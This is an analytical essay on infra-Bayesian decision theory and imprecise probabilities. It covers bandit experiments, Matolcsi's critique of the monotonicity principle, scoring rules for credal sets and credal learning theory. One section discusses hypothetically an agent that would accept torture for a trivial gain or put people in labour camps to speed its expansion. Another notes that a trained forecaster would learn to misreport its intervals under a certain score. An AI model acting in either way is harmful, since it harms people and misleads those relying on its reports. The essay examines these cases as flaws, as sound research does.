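In the second test the agent has Knightian uncertainty. Each of two arms pays 1 or nothing, and at every step an unknown mechanism resets the chances of a payout, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the arms' lowest chances, 0.3 and 0.4, and always pulls the second arm. The test compares it with Bayesian agents that are each certain of one combination of highest or lowest chances for the two arms. An agent certain of 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 for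 the second always pulls the first. If the true chances are 0.3 and 0.8, it earns on average 0.5 less per step than it would from the second arm. The infra-Bayesian agent's average loss per step relative to the better arm is at most 0.3, which happens when the true chances are 0.7 and 0.4.

These rivals are easy to beat. Aryal and colleagues grant that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed region would also pick the second arm, since it averages 0.6 and the first averages 0.5. So the test shows that a Bayesian's choice depends on a prior that the intervals don't supply, but it doesn't show that a sensible prior does worse. If the first arm's range were instead 0.3 to 0.9 and the second's 0.4 to 0.5, maximin would still choose the second arm, which is better by 0.1 in the worst case, but a Bayesian with a uniform prior would choose the first, which is better by 0.15 on average.

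The test reports regret, but maximin doesn't even minimise worst-case regret here. An agent that pulls the second arm with probability 5/8, and the first arm otherwise, never loses more than about 0.19 per step on average relative to the better arm. Its guaranteed reward is lower, at about 0.36 compared with 0.4 for maximin.

The infra-Bayesian agent also stays with the second arm even if the first keeps giving higher rewards. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, because the mechanism might be using the first arm as a lure. But if the chances of reward had settled at 0.7 and 0.4, the agent would lose an average of 0.3 per step for as long as it played. A designer who thought that possible would have to give the agent another law, under which the chances stay fixed.

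The third test is a small version of Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The predictor is right with probability α. Taking only the opaque box earns $10α on average. Taking both earns $11 when the predictor is wrong and $1 when it is right, which averages $(11 − 10α). These averages are equal at α = 0.55, and the agent correctly takes both boxes below that accuracy and only the opaque box above it.

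This result doesn't depend on pessimism. The agent knows α and all the payoffs, so it has a single distribution for each policy and nothing to learn. A Bayesian who compared policies by their expected reward would switch at the same point. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an evidential agent also takes one box, but say that it does so for the wrong reason. The test records only choices, so it can't be used to distinguish between agents' reasons.

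### The trap bandit

In the fourth test, one arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the arm that pays more often is also a trap that occasionally loses 1,000. The reported regrets imply that each run lasts 100 pulls and that each pull of the trap has a 1 percent chance of this loss. A pull of the trap therefore yields 9.6 less on average than a pull of the other arm, while in a safe world a pull of the poorer arm yields 0.4 less on average than a pull of the better one.

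The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm gives more reward, but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe or risky. The Bayesian agents have priors over both. Some are greedy and always pull the arm that currently looks best. Others use Thompson sampling: they draw one hypothesis at random from their current beliefs and act as if it were true. Regret in the table is how much less reward an agent gets than one that knows the true world.

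| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Agent's prior for "risky" | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
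| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulls the trap once before it learns which arm to avoid. A greedy Bayesian with an accurate prior does exactly as well. A greedy Bayesian with an inaccurate prior keeps pulling the trap until a catastrophe makes it stop, and its median regret is more than sixty times that of the other two.

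But the greedy agent falls into the trap only if its prior is very bad. The better-paying arm gains 0.4 per pull if the world is safe and loses 9.6 if it is risky, so it is worth pulling only if the probability of a risky world is below 4 percent. A designer who had no idea how risky the world was and put in 50 percent would have got a greedy agent that avoided the trap. The failure in the table occurs when the designer is 99 percent sure the world is safe but 99 percent of worlds are risky. Designers do make mistakes like that, but most priors would have been good enough here.

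When most worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent gives up 0.4 on nearly every pull. It can't learn that it is being too careful, because the arm it plays behaves the same way in safe and risky worlds. If the run were ten times as long, its regret would be about ten times as large. Median regret understates the Bayesian agent's losses in this setting, because it doesn't reflect the occasional risky world in which that agent loses about 600. Including those worlds, the Bayesian agent's average regret is roughly 6.5, still far below the infra-Bayesian agent's 40. Given these figures, the infra-Bayesian agent would do better on average than this trusting Bayesian if more than about 6 percent of worlds were risky.

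### Sets that are too wide

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the trap because its set allowed for a trap only on the better-paying arm. Suppose a cautious designer had also included worlds in which the worse-paying arm is the trap. With this wider set, once the agent knows which arm pays better, the lowest expected reward is −9.3 for that arm and −9.7 for the other. An agent that chooses the higher value will pull the better-paying arm, which is the trap in every risky world of the test. If the agent could also refuse to play, for a reward of 0, it would always refuse.

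A reader of the posts that introduced infra-Bayesianism objected that the worst thing that could happen to a person in the next few seconds is a fatal stroke, but nobody chooses plans by how well they turn out in that case. Kosoy replied that an infra-Bayesian agent doesn't either. It takes the worst case within each law, but it has an ordinary prior over the laws. One law can limit the probability of a stroke, and the agent can learn that this law holds. In her view, the agent assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn.

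An agent that plans for the worst case can prevent the vaguest law from deciding its choice by keeping the laws separate and giving each a prior probability. Suppose staying at home is worth 0.5, while going out is worth 0.9 under one law and anything from 0 to 1 under another. If the agent has Knightian uncertainty about which law is true, the worst case for going out is 0, so it stays at home. If it gives the first law a prior probability of 90 percent and the second 10 percent, the worst-case expected value of going out is 0.81, so it goes out.

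The prior gives less protection against excessive caution when the possible losses are large. If the second law allowed a loss of 1,000, the agent would stay at home unless that law's probability was below about 1 in 2,500. A precise Bayesian also has to take remote disasters seriously, but it can consider the disaster unlikely even if the vague description is true. If a law sets no limit on the disaster's probability, the infra-Bayesian agent has to treat the disaster as certain under that law.

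### The monotonicity principle

Learning can reduce this pessimism only about things the agent can observe. David Matolcsi, who studied the theory for about three months under Kosoy's mentorship, argues that the remaining pessimism can make an agent act as if nothing were bad.

The problem first appeared in infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension that Kosoy and Appel published in 2021. Its hypotheses describe the universe from the outside, and the agent locates itself in them by looking for where its own program is running. The agent cares only about which computations the universe runs, and a person's life counts as one of these. Under the monotonicity principle, the agent can want a program to run but can never want it not to run. Kosoy called this principle the weirdest and most controversial part of the framework in an interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*.

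The principle comes from how the theory treats levels of description. Any account of the universe, even one in terms of quantum fields, might be a coarse summary of a finer level that runs additional programs. The agent can therefore become certain that a program is running, but never that it isn't. If the agent disliked a program, the worst case would always be that the program was already running somewhere, whatever the agent did.

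Matolcsi claims that an ordinary infra-Bayesian agent ends up in the same position, given one moral premise. Someone offers the agent a deal: if it creates a new person and tortures him for a hundred years, a child gets an ice cream. His argument has four steps:

1. The badness of making *n* identical copies of a person suffer in exactly the same way grows more slowly than *n*.
2. The agent knows nothing about places it can't observe, such as the inside of quarks, so it assumes that they contain an enormous number of copies of this person suffering in this way.
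3. One more copy therefore adds almost nothing to the total badness.
4. Ice cream is good, so in the worst case there are no hidden copies of this child enjoying one, and its full value counts.

The agent accepts the deal. For instance, if badness grows with the square root of the number of copies, the first copy adds 1 unit of badness and the trillionth adds about 0.0000005.

Matolcsi supports the premise with the case of a computer that simulates someone's suffering and checks every step by computing it twice. In a sense it runs the simulation twice, but the double-checking hardly seems to make the suffering twice as bad. Kosoy goes further, telling Filan that the number of copies of a computation isn't well defined. A computer with thicker wires would raise the same question of how many copies are running.

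A precise Bayesian can accept the premise and still refuse the deal. It has no reason to expect more hidden copies of the torture than of the ice cream, so the value of one more copy shrinks equally for both, and the torture still outweighs the ice cream. The infra-Bayesian agent instead plans as if the unseen parts of the universe contain only bad things. The argument needs a limit on either the number of copies or how bad they can be in total. Without one, every option has an infinitely bad worst case, and the agent can't rank the options.

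Kosoy replied that the conclusion follows only if the agent has Knightian uncertainty that allows anything to be simulated somewhere. Physicalism assumes this because it makes hypotheses behave well when the agent moves to a finer description of the world. She conjectures that this matters for learning, but doesn't know whether it is necessary.

This is a good reply for ordinary infra-Bayesian agents. If the agent gives some prior probability to a law under which there are no hidden copies, the torture counts in full under that law, and the agent refuses whenever the law's probability times the badness of the torture exceeds the value of the ice cream. If the torture is a million times as bad as the ice cream is good, a probability just above one in a million is enough for the agent to refuse. Matolcsi's conclusion requires nearly every law in the agent's prior to allow hidden copies. In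 physicalism every hypothesis allows them, so the reply doesn't help there. Even for an ordinary agent, the designer has to choose the probability, because the two kinds of law make the same predictions about everything the agent will ever see.

Another reader objected, correctly, that an agent soon learns that the chair in its room isn't broken and then has no reason to break it. But Matolcsi's argument depends on places where the agent can't look.

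Kosoy has also suggested that the principle might be tolerable. If the available universe is finite, an agent can't spend the same resources on both suffering and happiness, so it would have little reason to create much suffering. Matolcsi answers that such an agent would have no objection to putting everyone on Earth in labour camps if this slightly sped up its expansion into space. That seems to me a sufficient reason not to give such an agent power, and Kosoy herself isn't proposing that anyone build an AI on her present assumptions.

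### A critical review and the replies to it

In 2023 Matolcsi raised wider doubts in a long, mostly critical review of the theory. He compared infra-Bayesian agents with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised Bayesian agent, whose hypotheses include every computable environment. He found very few good properties that had been proved for infra-Bayesian agents but not for AIXI. He considered AIXI's most serious flaw to be its inability to learn about traps without falling into them, a problem infra-Bayesianism had not set out to solve. He thought infra-Bayesianism improved on the classical treatment of non-realizable settings, but couldn't tell by how much. He also suspected that useful laws would have to be almost as detailed as complete hypotheses.

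The complaint about results is now partly out of date, because Kosoy, Appel and Pathak have proved regret bounds for robust bandits and more general decision problems. The complaint about traps still holds. The bounds apply only where an agent can recover from its mistakes, and the agent in the trap bandit avoided the trap because its designers had told it where one might be.

Matolcsi also doubted that a theory of ideal agents would help us understand real ones. He asked whether British generals could have predicted Napoleon's movements better if they had understood the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian optimisation. He expects advanced AI systems to be collections of heuristics, as people are. This objection applies equally to using expected utility to predict what such systems will do. It matters less to someone who wants a standard for designing agents.

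Matolcsi had praised the theory's handling of Newcomb's problem, but one reader objected that assigning infinite reward to wrong predictions only gives the agent the answer. Kosoy replied that the important comparison is between agents that learn. She said that a classical reinforcement learner handles the original Newcomb's problem but fails to reach the best reward in some repeated games of the same kind, while an infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches it if the game is pseudocausal. She conceded that this described what an algorithm should achieve and was not itself an algorithm. The Newcomb test that Aryal and colleagues ran doesn't check her claim, because their agent had nothing to learn.

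Another reader thought that the mistake in physicalism is to specify an agent's values as well as its abilities, and that it might work as a theory of abilities alone. That criticism fits the monotonicity principle, which restricts what an agent can want.

### Who chooses the set

A precise Bayesian needs a prior, which critics call an arbitrary choice. An infra-Bayesian agent needs a class of laws, a credal set for each law, and a prior over the laws. In the experiments, people wrote all three by hand.

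Kosoy proposes that a general agent favour simple laws. She described to Filan a variant of Solomonoff's prior, which gives each computer program a weight that falls with its length. In her version the programs can also consult an oracle, a source of answers that they don't compute themselves, and the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the answers. A short program that leaves much to the oracle is then a simple law that leaves much of the world open. But a program's length depends on the programming language, and for any hypothesis someone can invent a language that makes it short, so the prior is still arbitrary, though it is now over sets of distributions instead of single distributions.

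Precise and imprecise agents both depend on somebody's choice of priors, though a wrong choice harms them in different ways. A precise agent can't avoid this dependence by starting with a neutral prior. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* notes that no-free-lunch theorems rule out a prior that treats all environments as equally possible.

Filan asked what an agent would lose by simply averaging over its credal set. Kosoy's main answer was that any average turns the agent back into a precise Bayesian, with no guarantee if its prior is misspecified. A mistake about one part of the world can then spoil what the agent learns about another. Suppose every even-numbered bit in a stream is 0, and nine in ten of the odd-numbered bits are 1. A Bayesian has two hypotheses with equal prior probability:

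- Even bits are always 0, and odd bits are fair coin tosses.
- Even bits are 0 with probability 0.8, and odd bits are 1 with probability 0.9.

After 50 even bits and 50 odd bits, the agent considers the second hypothesis more than 1,000 times as likely as the first, because it predicts the odd bits much better. The agent now expects a fifth of the even bits to be 1, although every even bit so far has been 0. An agent that uses the law "even bits are always 0" assumes nothing about the odd bits, so they can't mislead it about the even ones.

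Sets have their own weakness, because a maximin choice depends on their edges. In the test with two intervals, raising the first arm's lower limit from 0.3 to 0.41 would make the agent switch arms, even if the arm's average payout stayed the same. A designer can learn a good deal about the average from a long record of payouts, but much less about the worst the mechanism could do, which is what the choice depends on.

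### When a designer wants a lower bound

Kosoy defends worst-case reasoning because it puts a lower bound on an agent's reward when some law in a learnable class is true. Best-case reasoning gives no comparable guarantee. A designer who has to assure other people that a system won't perform below some level needs this lower bound and can't substitute a high average for it.

In the trap bandit, the infra-Bayesian agent gives up about 39 units of utility in each safe world to avoid losing about 600 in each risky one. The severity of the catastrophe doesn't by itself justify this trade, because rewards are measured in utility and a Bayesian already counts the loss of 1,000 in full. The trade can be justified only if the designer distrusts any probability assigned to risky worlds. It has little benefit when there are good accident records. If nobody can say whether 1 percent or 99 percent of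 worlds contain traps, it protects the designer from a bad guess, provided the set includes the right traps.

Another defence is that pessimism is often accurate. One reader pointed out that people have already arranged cities, and evolution has arranged bodies, so that most random changes make them worse. An optimiser also tends to pick options whose value it has overestimated, so the results are usually worse than it estimated. The same reader noted that this reasoning fails where things are already worse than chance would make them, as in a minefield, where meteorites falling at random would clear some of the mines. The reader proposed that the agent assume unknown forces push the world towards a random state rather than the worst one. Such an agent might predict ordinary accidents better, but it would lose its lower bound, because an opponent, such as someone laying mines, can make things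 worse than chance would.

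## Training systems to report sets of probabilities

The trap bandit's designers wrote their agent's set of probabilities by hand. They might instead have trained a system to report a set, as developers already train systems to report single probabilities. Such training needs a score that compares each report with what happened, and the score must not reward a system for misreporting its probabilities.

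### Scores that reward honesty

The Brier score is the standard example for single probabilities. A forecaster reports a probability *q* for an event and receives a penalty of (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it doesn't. If the forecaster's real probability is *p*, its expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The report affects only the last term, which is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise. A forecaster that believes the probability is 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21 if it reports 0.7 and 0.25 if it reports 0.5 or 0.9. A score is strictly proper if reporting the true probability always gives a lower expected penalty than any other report. Some natural scores are not strictly proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the report and the outcome, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only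 0.30 for reporting 1.

De Finetti used the Brier score for a second argument that degrees of belief should obey the probability axioms. An agent that forecasts 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain receives a total penalty of 0.41 if it rains and 0.61 if it doesn't. Forecasts of 0.55 and 0.45 would have lowered these penalties to 0.405 and 0.605. De Finetti proved that forecasts are coherent as prices exactly when no alternative forecasts would receive a lower penalty whatever happens.

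Scores are better than prices for finding out what an agent believes. In *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues describe an agent that has to name a fair price to an opponent who already knows whether the event happened. The agent will lose money at any price between 0 and 1, and if its probability is 0.7, it minimizes its expected loss by naming a price of 1. Letting it name separate buying and selling prices is even less informative, because it can avoid any loss by buying only at 0 and selling only at 1, whatever it believes.

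### Why one number cannot score an interval

In 2012, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no strictly proper score exists for imprecise forecasts. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, generalise the result slightly and show that the following assumptions are inconsistent for interval forecasts of a single event:

- The penalty is a single number that depends only on the report and on whether the event happened.
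- Nearly identical intervals receive nearly identical penalties.
- If one report does at least as well as another whatever happens, an agent that finds the second acceptable must also accept the first.
- An agent finds no report acceptable except its own interval.

The conflict arises because an interval has two endpoints that can move independently. Take the intervals 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.8. One way to get from the first to the second is to slide the whole interval upwards. Another is to raise the upper end to 0.8 and then raise the lower end to 0.6. The penalty if the event happens changes smoothly along both routes, and it has the same starting and finishing values on each. It must therefore pass through every value in between on both routes, so some interval on the first route has the same penalty as a different interval on the second. (If the starting and finishing values are equal,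 the two original intervals already tie.)

The two intervals score the same if the event happens. If it doesn't, one of them scores at least as well as the other, so that interval does at least as well in both cases. An agent whose real belief is the other interval loses nothing by reporting this one, so the score is not strictly proper. The argument doesn't apply to precise forecasts because there is only one direct path from 0.3 to 0.7.

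Giving up the second assumption doesn't help much, because the penalty would then have to jump somewhere in every region of intervals, however small. Allowing infinite penalties doesn't help either.

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, show that no useful score meets a stricter requirement, which is that an honest report must have at least as good an expected score as any other report under every distribution in the forecaster's set. If a forecaster knows nothing, its set includes, for each outcome, the distribution that makes that outcome certain. Its honest report, "0 to 1", must therefore score at least as well as every other report whatever happens. But every other forecaster must also expect to do at least as well with its own honest report as with "0 to 1". Only a score that gives every report the same value meets both conditions.

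### Whether accuracy can favour imprecision

Some philosophers hold that beliefs are rational because of their accuracy, or closeness to the truth. In *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, Schoenfield (2017) argues that if measures of accuracy meet some plausible constraints, these philosophers must deny that imprecise beliefs are ever required and will have trouble even permitting them.

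Suppose precise forecasts receive Brier penalties, and the interval from 0 to 1 receives a fixed penalty whether or not the event happens. A forecast of 0.5 receives a penalty of 0.25 either way. If the interval's penalty were higher, 0.5 would be more accurate whatever happened, so someone who cared only about accuracy should not hold the interval. If it were lower, that person should not hold 0.5. Both beliefs can be rational for them only if the interval's penalty is also exactly 0.25, and then accuracy gives no reason to choose the interval over 0.5.

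Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler prove something similar for every interval. They keep numerical scores but let an agent regard beliefs other than its own as acceptable. They also add some modest conditions, such as that adding less accurate probabilities to a set can't improve its score. Every interval must then receive the same score as some single number within it. For example, if intervals are scored by their midpoints, an agent that knows nothing about a coin gets the same score as one that is sure the coin is fair. An agent guided only by such scores could switch between the two beliefs whenever it liked. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield consider this a defect of the standard accuracy-based approaches. Their paper *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily* offers an alternative on which arbitrarily moving from a precise belief to an imprecise one is always irrational, but arbitrarily moving the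 other way can be rational.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler agree that accuracy gives no reason to be imprecise, but they don't conclude that beliefs should be precise. In their view, an interval reflects the quality of the evidence. Someone who has tossed a coin dozens of times and someone who has never seen it tossed might be equally accurate with 0.5, though only the first has grounds for it. This is a sound defence of imprecise belief, but it doesn't help a developer whose score depends only on the report and the outcome.

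The philosopher James Joyce, who defends both accuracy and imprecision, holds that the penalty for an imprecise belief may be a set of numbers rather than one, as Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler report his view. With the Brier score, the interval from 1/3 to 2/3 would have penalties ranging from 1/9 to 4/9, while 0.5 has a penalty of 1/4. Which is better depends on the rule for comparing ranges. 0.5 is better if the rule compares the highest penalties. The interval is better if it compares the lowest, but then the interval from 0 to 1 is better still, because its lowest penalty is always zero. *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* concludes that only some measures of accuracy, paired with only some decision rules, favor imprecision.

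A different approach scores the gambles an agent accepts. *Scoring imprecise forecasts* (2023) compares an agent's set of gambles with an ideal set for the true state, which contains every gamble that doesn't lose in that state. An agent can fall short of the ideal by accepting gambles that lose or by declining gambles that pay. But a result credited to Van Camp limits this approach, because only a narrow class of sets is admissible under scores that meet certain natural conditions.

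### Scores that depend on a decision rule

Schervish and colleagues offer the agent a strictly proper score for single probabilities instead of sets, and ask which forecasts its decision rule allows. The answer depends heavily on the decision rule, as these examples with the Brier score show.

| Agent's probabilities for the event | Allowed by E-admissibility | Allowed by maximality | Chosen by maximin |
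|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 0.75 only | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.4 |

E-admissibility recovers the agent's exact set of distributions, even if the set has gaps. Maximality fills the gaps, which can add distributions that contradict something experts agree on. Suppose one expert gives events A and B probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, another gives them 0.6 and 0.8, and both consider the events independent. Averaging the two distributions gives A a probability of 0.5, but 0.56 if B happens, so the events are no longer independent.

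A maximin agent reports a single number. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 0.5 has the same penalty whatever happens, so the agent reports the forecast in its range closest to 0.5. Under another strictly proper score, the forecast with the same penalty whatever happens is about 0.577, so the agent in the first row would report that instead. An infra-Bayesian agent that starts with a credal set also uses maximin, so its forecasts would reveal little about the set.

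This method is consistent with the impossibility result because it never assigns a number to a set. It also doesn't reward the agent for revealing its set. An agent that uses E-admissibility makes one forecast at a time, and an observer learns the rest of its set only if the agent honestly lists the other forecasts it would have allowed.

Singh and colleagues try to reward a forecaster for reporting the whole set. The forecaster reports to a decision maker, who announces in advance a rule for acting on sets and gives the forecaster a share of what the decision earns. An honest report is then always among the best, but others do equally well if the rule respects every preference that all the distributions in the set share. For example, a maximin decision maker whose payoff is the Brier score acts on 0.6 whether the report is "0.6", "0.6 to 0.8" or "0.6 to 0.9". Singh and colleagues say that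 this limit also applies to Jason Konek's scores, which are based on a weighted average of the best and worst expected values.

Singh and colleagues solve this by making the rule random. The decision maker waits for the report, then draws a random weight and acts on the corresponding probability between the two ends of the interval. The forecaster knows only how the weight will be drawn. They prove that if every weight is possible, and the decision maker has a unique best action for each probability, the honest interval is the only best report.

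The proof depends on the forecaster evaluating its report for each possible weight, applying to its own set the same weight that the decision maker applies to the reported set. If the decision maker acts on the lower end of the reported interval, for example, the forecaster calculates its expected payment from the lower end of its own. Suppose the forecaster believes that the probability of rain is between 0.5 and 0.7, its payment is based on the Brier score, and all weights are equally likely. Its expected score is then about 0.0033 worse on average if it reports 0.6 than if it reports the interval.

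But the weight is drawn independently of the weather. If the decision maker acts on numbers spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.7, the average penalty is about 0.0033 higher than if it always acts on 0.6, whether or not it rains. So a forecaster that treats the draw as independent of the rain does better by reporting 0.6 than by honestly reporting its interval, whichever distribution in its set is correct. The impossibility result predicts this kind of problem, because averaging over the weights again gives one number for each report and outcome. The method therefore avoids the impossibility result only for forecasters that value reports as Singh and colleagues assume. A machine trained to minimise its average penalty over many cases doesn't value them that way, and under this Brier version of the score it would learn to shrink its intervals to single points.

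### Inferring a credal set from several data sets

A developer can also construct a credal set from data without rewarding anyone for reporting it. *Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) starts with several training sets, each drawn from its own distribution, as patient records from different hospitals might be. It builds a credal set from them and assumes that the next data set comes from a distribution in that credal set.

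One way to build the set is to fit a model to each training set and allow for a small error in each model. If two models give a disease probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, and up to a tenth of each model may be replaced by any distribution, the probability can range from 0.18 to 0.37. Another way is to use the fitted models to cap each outcome's probability. For each outcome, the developer takes the highest probability that any model gives it and divides that by the largest of these maxima across all outcomes. With three outcomes, maxima of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6 become caps of 0.5, 1 and 0.75.

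Another method takes lower probabilities from observed frequencies and extends them to other events with Walley's natural extension. In an example from Caprio and colleagues, one training set contains three 4s, three 5s and three 6s, and another contains six 5s and two 6s. The lower probability of each number is its smallest frequency in the sets where it appears, which gives 1/3 for a 4, 1/3 for a 5 and 1/4 for a 6. Ignoring the sets in which a number is absent keeps its lower probability above zero. However, every distribution in the resulting credal set then gives a 4 a probability of at least 1/3, so the credal set excludes the frequencies of the second training set, which has no 4s. If the next data set resembled that one, the theory's main assumption would be false.

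The risk bounds concern a learner that picks the hypothesis with the fewest errors on examples from the new distribution. Suppose it has 1,000 hypotheses and 1,000 examples. If some hypothesis makes no errors under the true distribution, classical theory guarantees with 95 percent confidence that the chosen one has an error rate of at most about 1 percent. If no hypothesis is perfect, the theory guarantees with the same confidence that the chosen one's error rate is within about 15 percentage points of the lowest.

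These classical bounds hold for any distribution and don't need a credal set. The set makes them tighter because the learner can leave some hypotheses out of the count. When a perfect hypothesis exists, the learner can leave out those that make no errors under any of the set's extreme distributions. The gain may be small, since the bound depends on the logarithm of the count. Leaving out half the hypotheses would lower the 1 percent figure only to about 0.92 percent.

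The theory gives a weaker guarantee when the chosen hypothesis is used under another distribution in the set. The bound on its error rate then grows by the set's diameter, the largest difference between the probabilities that any two distributions in the set assign to the same event. With a diameter of 0.2, a bound of 1 percent becomes 21 percent. A wider set is more likely to contain the true distribution, but it weakens this guarantee.

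When there are infinitely many hypotheses, Caprio and colleagues measure how well the hypotheses can fit random noise under each extreme distribution, and use the highest value. The resulting bound is looser than the classical one, but a learner can calculate it without knowing the true distribution.

All the credal bounds assume that the true distribution belongs to the set. This is weaker than assuming that one fitted model is exactly right, but it is still a realizability assumption, and Caprio and colleagues leave guaranteeing it to future work. Their results also cover only a loss that counts errors. They report synthetic experiments, one of which confirms that the credal bound is tighter than the classical one when a perfect hypothesis exists, and they plan to test the theory on real data. They also cite neural networks built with imprecise probabilities, which they say have improved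 accuracy and uncertainty estimates.

### Predictors and agents

Credal sets can be used in training even if the system doesn't report them. In *Credal Learning*, Campagner studies systems that learn from imprecise labels, such as a doctor's judgement that some diagnoses are less likely than others. The trained model still outputs one distribution for each case.

Suppose a doctor puts the probability of a disease between 0.6 and 0.9, and the loss is the squared difference between the model's probability and the true one. An optimistic learner uses the lowest loss over the doctor's range, so any prediction from 0.6 to 0.9 has a loss of zero. A pessimistic learner uses the highest loss, so its best prediction is the midpoint, 0.75. Campagner proves that this general kind of learning is possible even if the doctor's ranges sometimes miss the true probability, provided they are close enough to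 it on average. Campagner also identifies a compromise between optimism and pessimism that has the best worst-case guarantee.

Outputting a credal set does not by itself make a model an imprecise agent. If a weather model reports a probability range of 0.5 to 0.7 and its user always acts on 0.6, the user chooses as a precise Bayesian would. Singh and colleagues make the same point about any decision maker that applies fixed weights to a reported set. The choices become imprecise only when someone applies a rule such as maximin or maximality to the whole set.

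The credal sets above describe data that do not depend on the learner's predictions. An infra-Bayesian agent's laws must also cover how people or predictors may respond to its policy. Such an agent could learn from several hospitals' records how symptoms vary from place to place, but its designer would still have to supply the limits on how patients might react to its treatment decisions.
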